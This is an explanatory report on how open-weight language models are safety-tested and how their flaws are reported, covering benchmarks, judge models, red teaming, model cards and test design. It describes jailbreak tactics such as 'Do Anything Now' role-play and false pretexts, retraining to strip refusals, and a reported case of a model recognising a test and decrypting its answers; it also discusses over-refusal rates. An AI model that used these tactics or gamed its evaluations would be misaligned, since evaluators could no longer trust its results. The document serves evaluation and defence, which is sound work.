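# Safety tests and flaw reporting for open-weight language models

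## What open-weight models are and how their safety is usually checked

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run, copy and change it. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model calculates the likelihood of each possible next token (a short piece of text) from the text so far. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights start out roughly random, and training on enormous amounts of text adjusts them to make the actual next token more likely. A second, shorter round of training adjusts them again so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. Any tendency to refuse, for example when asked to explain nerve agents, comes from the weights and not from a rule written in the code. Testers therefore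 have to run the model and examine its output, because reading the code reveals very little about how safe it is.

Safety testing tries to establish, before people rely on a model, how it responds to harmful requests and whether it gives harmful answers to harmless ones. Flaw reporting starts later, when someone outside the company finds behaviour that the developer did not intend and wants it addressed. The software security field has about thirty years of practice in handling such reports, much more than the AI field has. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of harms from AI as largely ad hoc.

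### What changes once copies are out

Many people know language models only through a company's service. The company keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send in prompts (the text a model responds to) through a website or an API, a channel by which one program calls another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the company can intervene because all the traffic passes through it. The company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules, and use filters before and after the model to block harmful requests and answers. It can also undo an update. OpenAI did this with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm.

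An open-weight release is a set of files that users can download. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If OpenAI took the page down, every existing copy would still work. The company also has no general way to see what people do with those copies, because the prompts never reach it. A developer can supply a filter with the weights, but it is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. Users can also retrain the weights to remove refusals, and people have already made thousands of model variants for that purpose.

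Responsibility also becomes unclear. One group trains a model, another adapts it, a third merges it with another model, and a fourth builds a product on the result, possibly in four different countries. If the product does harm, it may be hard to establish whose change caused it, or even which model the product is built on.

Open release makes a model easier for outsiders to test. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a closed service often cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a fault once the company has repaired it. Anyone who has the weights can keep that exact model, rerun a failing prompt as often as they like, and give the whole set-up to someone who doubts the result. Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations. Casper and colleagues credit the Chinese company DeepSeek's open release of its R1 model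 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best then available.

### Use and misuse in late 2026

Open-weight models now do a lot of ordinary commercial work. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs adapted versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000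 each to run. Neither company had paid the developers anything. Because the models are free to download, sales figures, the usual measure of a technology's spread, are a poor guide to how widely they are used. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing where it came from.

The chairmen of the two committees are arguing for policy changes, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. But the figures on use come from the companies themselves, and copies are hard to trace regardless of a model's country of origin.

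Attackers use these models too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency saw no new kinds of weakness and thought that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Because the resellers sell access to models behind an API, open-weight models are one source of the problem among others, and the agency did not say how much they contribute.

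The House Homeland Security Committee describes a case in which somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool, software meant for probing one's own defences, driven by a DeepSeek model. The committees also put the cost of removing the safeguards from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

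### The usual checks

Before release, a developer will typically run some benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. HarmBench, for instance, contains requests for harmful help, and a model scores well by refusing them. A model that refused everything would get full marks, which is why developers pair it with something like XSTest, whose harmless prompts merely resemble harmful ones. The kind of confusion at issue appears in Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024): "How do you kill the lights in this room?" shares a verb with a question about killing Casey, and a crude safeguard would block both. (Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit that develops the Olmo models and publishes their training data and code along with the weights.)

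Some benchmarks contain jailbreaks, prompts that people wrote to get past a model's safeguards. The best-known family is called Do Anything Now. A typical one tells the model to play a character who has no rules and to answer the forbidden question as that character. The safety tests in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an earlier family of Ai2 models, include 300 prompts that combine such templates with harmful requests from HarmBench.

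A judge, the person or model that labels each output, then decides whether each answer counts as a refusal. When there are thousands of answers, the judge is usually a model. In its benchmark runs, Ai2 uses WildGuard, a guard model, which is a separate model that screens prompts or answers for harmful content. A company might also put a guard model in front of a customer chatbot to stop a request for a bomb recipe before it reaches the main model. *WildGuard* (2024) describes further training Mistral-7B, an existing small model, to spot harmful prompts, spot harmful answers and tell refusals from compliance.

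These checks produce a table of scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a more recent Ai2 model family, includes a table that compares the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with other models on several safety benchmarks, using WildGuard's labels to score them. Scores on XSTest range from 78.1 to 93.9. Another of the benchmarks, WildGuard-Test, has 1,725 items and comes from WildGuard's developers. Ai2 therefore built the model, the judge and one of the tests. A blind spot in one could easily recur in the others, though the arrangement is not improper and all three are open to inspection.

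*Tulu 3* reduces a table like this to one final safety score, the unweighted average of all its benchmarks. One model in its results scored 94.7 on HarmBench, 93.3 on XSTest and 62.0 on the Do-Anything-Now prompts. Those three scores average 83.3, which sounds fairly safe even though the model, by WildGuard's labels, failed to refuse about 114 of 300 prompts built from well-known jailbreaks. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for, so it can't be judged from the average alone.

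The other standard check is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A tester might ask for a phishing email, get a refusal, say that it is for staff training, and get the email. Programs can do this too. Ai2 reported in 2024 that its WildTeaming software found up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems. Red teaming finds problems that no fixed list contains. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI* that many high-impact risks have been discovered through red teaming and monitoring deployed systems, while benchmarks mainly serve for standard comparisons. However, red-teaming findings are hard to interpret. If ten people spend a week on a model and report three alarming answers, a reader also needs to know how many attempts they made, who chose the prompts, and whether another ten people would have found a similar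 number. An informal exercise often leaves no record of this, and its results are even harder to interpret if the team finds nothing.

Developers publish the results in a technical report or a model card, which is the developer's description of a model, its uses, its limits and its test results. The card for a summarising model might state that it handles English business documents, that nobody should use it for medical records, and what it scored on a particular test. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, looking for safeguards that matter especially once weights are public. For six of the models, they found a description of some safety-minded selection of training data, often in a few sentences. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers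 with the model. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, as Casper and colleagues note, but an outsider cannot tell.

The usual practice is a handful of scores and some probing, partly because nobody has agreed on what the checks should establish. In August 2024, Ai2 wrote that "we do not even have a unified definition of what constitutes safe AI", because an appropriate answer depends on culture and context. Its accompanying principles treated safety as a technical problem to work on openly, continuously, and in languages beyond English. That same month, hackers at the DEF CON security conference tried out a formal way of judging flaw reports on Ai2's OLMo model. Ai2's position has changed little since. Its current statement, *Research principles*, also offers no definition of safe AI. It calls safety a "research problem", repeats that "there's no simple safe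 or unsafe implementation", and says that how to build highly capable models that minimise harm is still unsolved.

Without an agreed target, a score can stop measuring what people care about. Ai2's *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3*, from September 2026, describes a measure built by Soham Padia, a master's student at Northeastern University, to score how strongly a piece of text pushes Olmo 3 towards kinder, fairer and safer responses. The score was based on a pattern in the model's internal activity, which Padia had derived from 135 pairs of better and worse answers. Padia turned the measure into a public game, which drew roughly 600 entries from a few dozen people. The top 36 were all unreadable strings of symbols and word fragments. The best entry in plain English, a misspelt appeal to kindness and respect, came 37th, with a score about 2.7 times lower than the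 winner's. One player had run an automated search for high-scoring text, so players did not find the weakness purely by accident. Padia had expected thoughtful writing about values to do well, and discovered the problem only by letting strangers try to beat the measure.

### Words for what goes wrong

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading what should stay secret, altering what should stay intact, or stopping the system from working. This is in substance the definition behind CVE, the software industry's numbered public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Safety engineers speak instead of a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and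 "vulnerability" in the same words and distinguish them by which profession uses each term. The narrower security definition is more useful here because it shows that some language model flaws fall outside the term "vulnerability".

A hypothetical pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and connects it to customer records. If a stranger can type an instruction that makes the bot reveal another customer's prescriptions, that is a vulnerability. Letting the bot give dosage advice without a pharmacist checking it is a hazard. If a customer takes the wrong dose on the bot's advice and falls ill, that is an incident. The bot might also get doses wrong far more often in Spanish than in English, even though the developer states in the model card that the model is equally accurate in both. A security team could reasonably say this is outside its responsibilities because there was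 no attack or data leak, but the developer clearly should be told.

For that kind of case Cattell and colleagues proposed the term "flaw", by which they mean unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the stated intent and scope. Intent is what the developer says the model is for and how well it should do it. Scope is the stated limits of its intended operation, including faults the developer already knows about. (Longpre and colleagues use the word more broadly, and count breaches of policies that nobody has written down.)

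The word "unexpected" is there because these models are known to make mistakes often. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter as a comparison. A report that the filter let one junk email through is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for new training data. A report that gives an easy recipe for getting any email past the filter is more useful. At the other extreme, a single example is enough if the developer would not accept the output even once. Most complaints about a language model fall between these extremes, and judging one means comparing the behaviour with what the developer said to expect. If the developer writes only "for research purposes" in the model card, there is little to compare it with.

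## Stating what the model is supposed to do

Developers of language models tend to publish many scores and very little about what the model is for. McGregor, Anoke and Judd, all of the Digital Safety Research Institute at the non-profit UL Research Institutes, published *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (2024) as the DEF CON trial opened. It argued that outsiders have no way to show that a model is flawed when developers say so little about its purpose. If a flaw is behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, a model whose card states neither "cannot be flawed", however badly it behaves. A user may find that it fails at a task, but the developer never said the model was meant for that task, so the user has no stated purpose to report the failure against.

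Benchmark scores don't replace a statement of what a model is supposed to do. The developers of WildGuard, Ai2's guard model, had published its results on tests of toxicity, self-harm and other hazards. McGregor, Anoke and Judd asked whether a social network could rely on it to replace the human moderators of English posts in South Africa. The network needs to know what would go wrong with its own posts, but the scores come from datasets that imitate some general task, often with no particular use in mind.

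Publishing a score also doesn't commit a developer to a level of performance. A developer who publishes a 93 may think it good enough, may plan to improve it, or may never have thought about it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), an account of the DEF CON trial, argues that without the designers' interpretation, no one can tell from a measure how the system should perform or for which uses. A model that refuses 99% of the prompts that would draw out toxic text will still produce billions of toxic answers if enough people use it. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the developer committed to refusing 99% or 99.99% of such prompts.

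### Two definitions of a flaw

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope. This wording is slightly misleading, because their own procedure lets a developer reject a report for being out of scope. The reviewer checks whether the behaviour falls within the scope the developer set and contradicts the stated intent. For example, missed Finnish spam is not a flaw in a spam filter whose developer excluded Finnish email, but a pattern of it may well be one if the developer promised to handle Finnish.

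Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An implicit policy is an unwritten expectation. The sample report in their paper describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of two OpenAI models through the API, and the reporter objects that this breaks an "implicit expectation" that weights stay secret. Nobody could hold that expectation of an open-weight model. So even an unwritten policy depends on what the developer was trying to do, and somebody has to work that out. (The two camps overlap: Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face is a lead author of both papers.)

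DeepSeek's V4, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how each definition applies when a model card says little about what the model is supposed to do. The only sentence on intended uses in V4's technical documentation describes it as a general-purpose model for "everyday use, such as question-answering scenarios and general agent tasks" (DeepSeek, 2026). Under acceptable use policy, the documentation lists only the MIT License for the downloadable weights, which permits almost any use. The card posted with the weights gives results on more than 40 benchmarks of knowledge, coding, mathematics and similar skills, but it includes no safety results and excludes no uses. The nearest thing to guidance is a table that matches the model's fastest mode to routine tasks and "low-risk decisions".

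Suppose a parent asks V4 how much paracetamol a toddler can take, and V4 recommends an overdose. Suppose it also makes the same mistake on dozens of similar questions. Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, the parent can point to the words "question-answering", but DeepSeek promised no level of accuracy and can reply that mistakes are normal. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, the report clearly counts, because nearly everybody expects an assistant not to recommend dangerous doses for children. This broader definition works less well for milder complaints, such as a report that V4 flatters its users or leans to one side in politics. The person reporting and DeepSeek may disagree about whether any implicit policy exists, and no document can settle the question. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is reportable involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior"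 that others may dispute.

Harm from a use nobody listed is harder to classify. A letting agency might take an open-weight model intended for summarising business documents and use it to rank prospective tenants, and the model might mark down people with foreign names. Under Cattell and colleagues' basic definition, this isn't a flaw in the model, and the developer could reasonably object that the agency chose the use. For such cases, Cattell and colleagues provide a panel of independent adjudicators. The panel asks whether the use has become common and, if so, how severe and widespread the harm is, then consults the developer. It can recommend adding the use to the model card. It can also decide that the problem deserves publication even though it falls outside the model's scope. Longpre and colleagues would accept the report about tenants from the start.

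The difference makes sense because the two groups had different purposes. Longpre and colleagues designed a form for receiving reports, and rejecting a report of a real danger does more damage than accepting a weak complaint. Cattell and colleagues designed a way to decide whether a report is right. It seems unfair to rule against a developer by a standard it had no chance to read beforehand, so the written statement is the better basis for that decision, provided it contains enough to judge by.

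### What to write down

Cattell and colleagues start with a mission statement, a description of what the model is supposed to do. Their example is a malware detector that classifies Windows programs as malicious or benign and counts unwanted software, such as adware, as malicious. Without the mention of adware, the developer and someone reporting a flaw could disagree over whether failing to flag an adware program was a failure.

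The developer then gives measures that are as precise as possible. The developer of the malware detector states a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless program in 1,000 and misses one malicious program in ten. These rates apply to the accumulated data of each customer with more than 100 machines, so a firm with 20 machines can't use one bad week to claim that the detector falls short of them.

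Developers can easily leave out whom the rate applies to. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prize-winner's account from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a model card that included a promise to refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The prize-winner wonders whether a 90% refusal rate for toxic questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card. That depends on whether the 95% applies to each group separately or only to all of them together, which the developer has to specify.

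Measures also need a margin of error. If a developer promises, with no margin, that an image generator will show professionals in proportion to US demographics, then any deviation is strictly speaking a violation. Cattell and colleagues expect that adjudicators might let a small deviation pass if it were normal for the industry, but a stated margin would avoid the argument. Promises can also conflict, so a careful developer would write down which takes priority. For example, a moderation system may be unable both to enforce its rules consistently and to treat political groups equally if one group breaks the rules far more often.

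Cattell and colleagues see the main purpose of scope as excluding known problems that the developer does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, in the next year. One of their examples is a language model released "with no protections", for which prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads) are out of scope. Exclusions can have exceptions. Microsoft leaves prompt injections out of its bounty programme unless they expose other users' privileged information. Exclusions also have to be where a reporter will look. Ai2 warns in its general *Responsible use guidelines* that its tools cannot replace advice from qualified professionals, but somebody who reads only one model's card could easily miss that.

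Finally, the developer has to say whether the statement covers the model alone or the whole system around it. A language model may produce hate speech, and the developer should disclose this in the model card. If the developer adds a detector that blocks hate speech, they can promise in a separate system card that it won't reach the user. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues recommend documenting the whole system's performance, after finding during the trial that their guard model's settings were more permissive than they expected.

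That advice is awkward to apply to open-weight models, because the developer often doesn't build the final system. Ai2 can state how OLMo behaves with WildGuard in one configuration, but not how it behaves when someone runs it without WildGuard. One solution is for both the developer and the deployer to state what they intend. Cattell and colleagues' definition of intent includes purposes set by those who deploy a model. A company like Airbnb could publish what its own Qwen-based system should do and accept reports of where it falls short.

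### Permitted, forbidden and common uses

A developer can list the uses it forbids and leave all others open, which McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues call denylisting. The DEF CON panel took this approach to legal advice after a participant got OLMo to invent laws. The alternative, allowlisting, is to list the permitted uses and treat all others as unsupported. If the model card doesn't mention scuba diving, a diver can assume under a denylist that the developer doesn't object to using the model to plan a dive, but should assume under an allowlist that nobody has checked the model for that use.

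Denylists are easier to write and can grow with experience. The panel's advice to participants, *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* by AI Village (the volunteer group that hosted the trial), suggested probing dive planning as a use and compared the resulting warnings to the suffocation warnings on plastic bags. But a use generally gets onto a denylist only after someone has shown that it is dangerous. Allowlists are closer to normal practice in safety engineering, where engineers collect evidence that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting. A short allowlist would look odd, though, on a model that its developer advertises as able to do almost anything.

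McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues think a combination is probably best. They also suggest that developers who lack the expertise to judge reports about a use should consider forbidding it and training the model to refuse. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the list serves mainly as a warning to people who want to use the model responsibly.

No developer can list every use. McGregor, Anoke and Judd would start with the uses that matter most, judged by how likely people are to try them and how likely and severe the harm would be. They would keep adding uses until the two lists cover most of what people will probably do with the model.

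Cattell and colleagues add a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. The developer sets a threshold, such as a percentage of users or a number of deployments, and reviews actual use every three or six months. Any use above the threshold goes into the card, even if the developer had not planned for it, and people can then report flaws in that use. Eventually an independent body might keep a shared catalogue of uses, each with its own number.

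They leave the threshold blank, and choosing one is difficult. Willison (2024) quotes a Washington Post sample of 458 chatbot queries, in which 18% of the conversations were homework help and 7% were coding, so a 10% threshold would leave out coding. Anyone could also push a use below the threshold by splitting its category, such as by counting chemistry homework separately from history homework. A frequency rule would also exclude uses that are dangerous but rare, as asking a model for drug doses may be, whereas McGregor, Anoke and Judd's weighting by severity would probably include them.

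Developers of open-weight models don't see users' prompts, but they can at least ask people how they intend to use a model. According to Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, anyone who downloads WildGuard from Ai2's page has to state their intended use in a form. The answers could inform a review of common uses, although people may answer carelessly, and anyone who gets a copy elsewhere doesn't fill in the form.

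### What recent cards contain

Some recent cards are much fuller than DeepSeek's. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 for commercial and research use in several languages. According to the card text in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, Meta intends the instruction-tuned versions for "assistant-like chat and visual reasoning tasks". NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces the card's exclusions, which cover illegal uses, uses that Meta's policies prohibit, and any language or capability that the card doesn't list as supported. Meta trained the model on 200 languages but supports only 12, so under this allowlist a report about harmful answers in isiZulu would be out of scope.

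According to NVIDIA, Google's 2026 card for Gemma 4 describes a broad set of intended uses. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 32B* (2025) gives a more modest purpose, describing the model family as designed "to enable the science of language models". NVIDIA distributes the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists the model's uses as text generation, reasoning, coding and work with software tools. It also includes a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model, so it is unclear who is promising that the model can do these things.

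DeepSeek, Meta and Ai2 (for WildGuard) all describe uses for their models without committing to a success rate for any use. The WildGuard card gives the language as English, states what the model is meant to classify, and warns that it will sometimes be wrong, but doesn't give an expected error rate. It also doesn't list social media posts, so the South African network would be using WildGuard for something its card doesn't cover.

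### Promising as little as possible

If a model has a flaw only when it fails to do what its model card claims, a developer could reduce the number of flaws by claiming less. The organisers at DEF CON avoided this problem by deliberately making lofty claims for OLMo, including support for all common uses, so that participants would have plenty to attack. A company protecting its reputation has a strong incentive to claim less. Cattell and colleagues concede that a developer who releases a base model, meant for others to adapt and build into larger systems, has in effect already excluded many possible reports.

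A hospital that reads "research only" on a model card might still choose another model, even if the card says little else about intended use. But this only helps if buyers read cards and have alternatives, and a free model that scores well is tempting whatever its card leaves out.

The common use clause is a stronger reply because it takes part of the decision away from the developer. A company could call its model a research tool, but if thousands of firms were using it to answer customers, customer service would still be in scope. But the developer has to adopt the clause first, and early on would also be counting the uses. Longpre and colleagues' broad definition applies without the developer's consent, since a developer can't cancel an implicit policy by staying silent. Under that definition, a flaw report would be considered, but the developer wouldn't have to accept it.

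Some developers voluntarily look beyond what they say their models are for. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, recommends two open-weight models for classifying content and advises against using them as chatbots. It still reports safety tests of them in chat, because with open models "it is possible for someone to use the models in this way". Meta also invites reports of problems other than a model failing to behave as Meta said it would. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* mostly restricts what users may do, but it also asks people to report bugs and any "other problems that could lead to a violation".

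These replies only partly close the loophole, because neither definition requires a developer to promise anything. Pressure to write a proper card therefore has to come from customers, distributors or the law.

### An invented claim about harassment

The South African question can be turned into a claim that someone could test. Imagine a small company that releases an open-weight guard model for social networks and writes this in its card:

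> On public social media posts written in English by people in South Africa, the model flags at least 95% of posts that contain harassment and at most 2% of harmless posts.

The claim needs both figures, because a model that flagged every post would catch all the harassment. One percentage is a share of the harassing posts and the other is a share of the harmless ones. Suppose a network receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 contain harassment. A model that only just meets the claim catches 950 of these and wrongly flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless posts. About two-thirds of the posts it flags are therefore harmless, even though the claim is true. That might be fine if human moderators look at every flagged post, but the flags would be a poor basis for deleting posts automatically, so the company adds that the model is for choosing posts for human review.

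The company also has to define its terms. It defines harassment as threats, or as abuse or degrading insults aimed at a particular person or group. People who know South African usage must judge this, because a word that means little to an American may be a serious slur in Johannesburg. Some posts are neither harassment nor harmless, such as an advertisement for a fraudulent investment, and these count towards neither figure. The company excludes private messages, images, and posts that mix English with another language. The last exclusion is large, because many South Africans switch languages mid-sentence, but at least a network can see it before relying on the model.

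The claim covers only the guard model, in its released version and at its default setting for how readily it flags a post. If a network changes that setting or retrains the model, the company's figures no longer apply. The 95% rate is for all harassing posts combined, so the claim could still be true if the model caught only 80% of the harassment aimed at Zimbabwean migrants. People could report that as a broken promise only if the company had promised a rate for each targeted group.

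## Building a test from a stated claim

The company now has to test its promise about South African posts. It has already specified that the guard model should flag posts that meet the company's definition of harassment and leave harmless posts alone. It still has to decide which posts the promise covers, take a sample of them, lock the model's settings, collect the outputs, label the posts and compare the results with a pass mark.

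### Choosing the posts

The population is everything the promise covers, in this case public English posts by people in South Africa. The company might narrow this to posts on four named networks over the next three months. It should collect the posts as they appear, because moderators will already have removed much of the worst harassment from any archive.

Nobody can label every post, so the company takes a sample. If 1% of posts contain harassment, a random sample of 2,000 would include only about 20, too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Posts that users have reported contain far more harassment, but people mostly report blatant cases, which are probably also easier for the model to catch. Posts that the guard model has flagged would be useless, since its catch rate on those is 100% by definition.

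A better method is to combine the reported posts with a random sample of the rest. Suppose users reported 5,000 of 100,000 posts. Annotators, who label the posts, read all 5,000 and find 600 that contain harassment. They also read a random tenth of the other 95,000 and find 40 more. Each of those 40 stands for ten posts, so probably about 400 harassing posts went unreported.

If the model flags 590 of the 600 and 30 of the 40, the correct estimate is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%, because each of the 40 stands for ten posts. The company has therefore not kept its promise. A simple count gives 620 out of 640, or 97%, which would lead the company to announce that it had.

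### Running the model and setting the pass mark

The results depend on more than the weights, so the company needs to record the model's version, its threshold for flagging a post, the instructions sent with each post and the maximum text length. If the model picks its tokens partly at random, the same post can get different results on different runs. The company therefore also fixes the temperature, which controls this randomness, and the number of runs per post. One run is sensible here because a network would check each post once. The company keeps every output, including errors, and counts an error as a failure to flag, since no moderator would see that post.

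Annotators who know South African usage label the posts without seeing the model's output. They will sometimes disagree, so the company needs a rule for split votes before labelling starts.

The company should also set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Suppose the mark is 95% and the model catches 93% of the harassing posts. Somebody will notice that a few of the missed posts were arguably not harassment, or that a lower threshold for flagging posts would have caught enough of them. Those points may be correct, but nobody would have looked for them if the score had been 96%. If the company lowers the threshold, it needs fresh posts for the next test, because it chose the new threshold to suit the old ones. It must also decide how far above 95% a sample has to score, because scores vary slightly between samples.

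Chat models are harder to test than guard models. A guard model either flags a post or doesn't, which is easy to count. To test a claim that a chat model refuses to write harassing messages, testers need a sample of requests and a judge to decide whether each reply complied with the request. Most public safety tests work this way, and many of their problems come from the judge.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

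Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a lack of construct validity with a deliberately silly safety test that counts a response as bad if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule consistently, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

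The mistakes in real tests are less obvious. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a study of jailbreaks. Each was meant to request something AI companies' policies forbid, but one was just a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one was clearly a request for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category as if the models were breaking an explicit ban.

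A test also loses validity if the model has trained on it. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web and people post test questions there. Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes how answers to a web-search test leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. The testing company Gray Swan says in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that it keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Open weights make it easier to keep test items secret, because an outside tester can run the model without sending the prompts to its developer. The guard model company can use posts written after the model finished training.

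An overall score can hide weak results for one group, as the company's 95% could for harassment of Zimbabwean migrants. Averaging several benchmarks can also mislead. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle contextual harm. An average of the eight scores may therefore count strict refusal several times.

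### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A developer can nearly always reduce the number of harmful answers by making a model refuse more. For example, a tester might give two chat models 100 requests for harassing messages and 100 harmless requests, such as one for a firm note to a noisy neighbour. Suppose the first model refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 35 of the harmless ones, while the second refuses 92 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would rank the first model higher, even though it refuses far more harmless requests. A school might still prefer the first model, and a company that helps people write complaints probably wouldn't, but each needs both figures to choose sensibly.

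The judge also has to label refusal and harm separately. *WildGuard* gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. A correct answer and a refusal are both harmless, so a harm label alone doesn't show whether the model helped or refused.

The company's 2% limit applies to harmless posts in general, so it has to test a representative sample of them. Almost any model will look helpful if the sample contains only requests for recipes, while a sample made up entirely of prompts that resemble dangerous requests will produce a much higher refusal rate than ordinary users experience. A separate set of harmless posts that resemble dangerous ones, such as friends jokingly threatening each other over football, would help to explain the errors.

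*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals because it covers only harms that nearly everybody condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, as a determined attacker would, but tests closed models through their companies' own services. This fairly compares what an attacker can get, but it doesn't separate the closed models' behaviour from the effect of any filters in those services. Readers also need the two separate rates, because an overcautious model and a permissive one can get the same combined score.

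### WildGuard's test set and HarmBench

Ai2 built WildGuard's test set in 2024 to check guard models. The items are pairs of prompts and responses, nearly all written by language models. The prompts cover 13 kinds of harm in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Some are direct requests, and others use jailbreak tactics that Ai2 extracted from real conversations. The set also includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. To get both a refusal and a compliant response to each prompt, the researchers told models which to give.

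Three annotators then labelled every pair. *WildGuard* reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was harmful. The researchers used the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, which will have removed some of the hardest cases. The same process produced much of WildGuard's training data, so WildGuard probably has an advantage on this test over guard models from other developers.

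Ai2 still used the test set for Olmo 3 in 2025, but the original comparison with guard models such as Llama-Guard2 is now history.

HarmBench tests whether attacks can get a chat model to comply with harmful requests. *HarmBench* (2024) argued that earlier evaluations were hard to compare, and reported results, now dated, for 18 red-teaming methods and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) explains that the benchmark sorts requests by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by function. The functional groups include standard requests, requests with a realistic background story, and requests for copyrighted text. A classifier, trained to imitate human judgement, labels the responses. The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

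AI Village's *Rubric*, written for participants at DEF CON, criticised HarmBench's cybercrime category for covering only hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. It also criticised the copyright prompts, many of which just insert a song title and an artist into a request for lyrics. AI Village thought it would be better to supply the first two verses and see whether the model continues them correctly, since a model might refuse the direct request and still reproduce the song. Researchers were still using HarmBench in 2026.

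### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, developed AILuminate as a standard test for general-purpose chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard. Contractors supplied 24,000 prompts in English. Half are for practice, and the other half form a confidential official set with 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate users who ask directly for something harmful, and others imitate users who know a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker. In a related pilot study, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement.

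The judge combines several models. MLCommons keeps the exact combination secret because a developer could otherwise use the judge to filter a model's responses, and the model would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. MLCommons designed the judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

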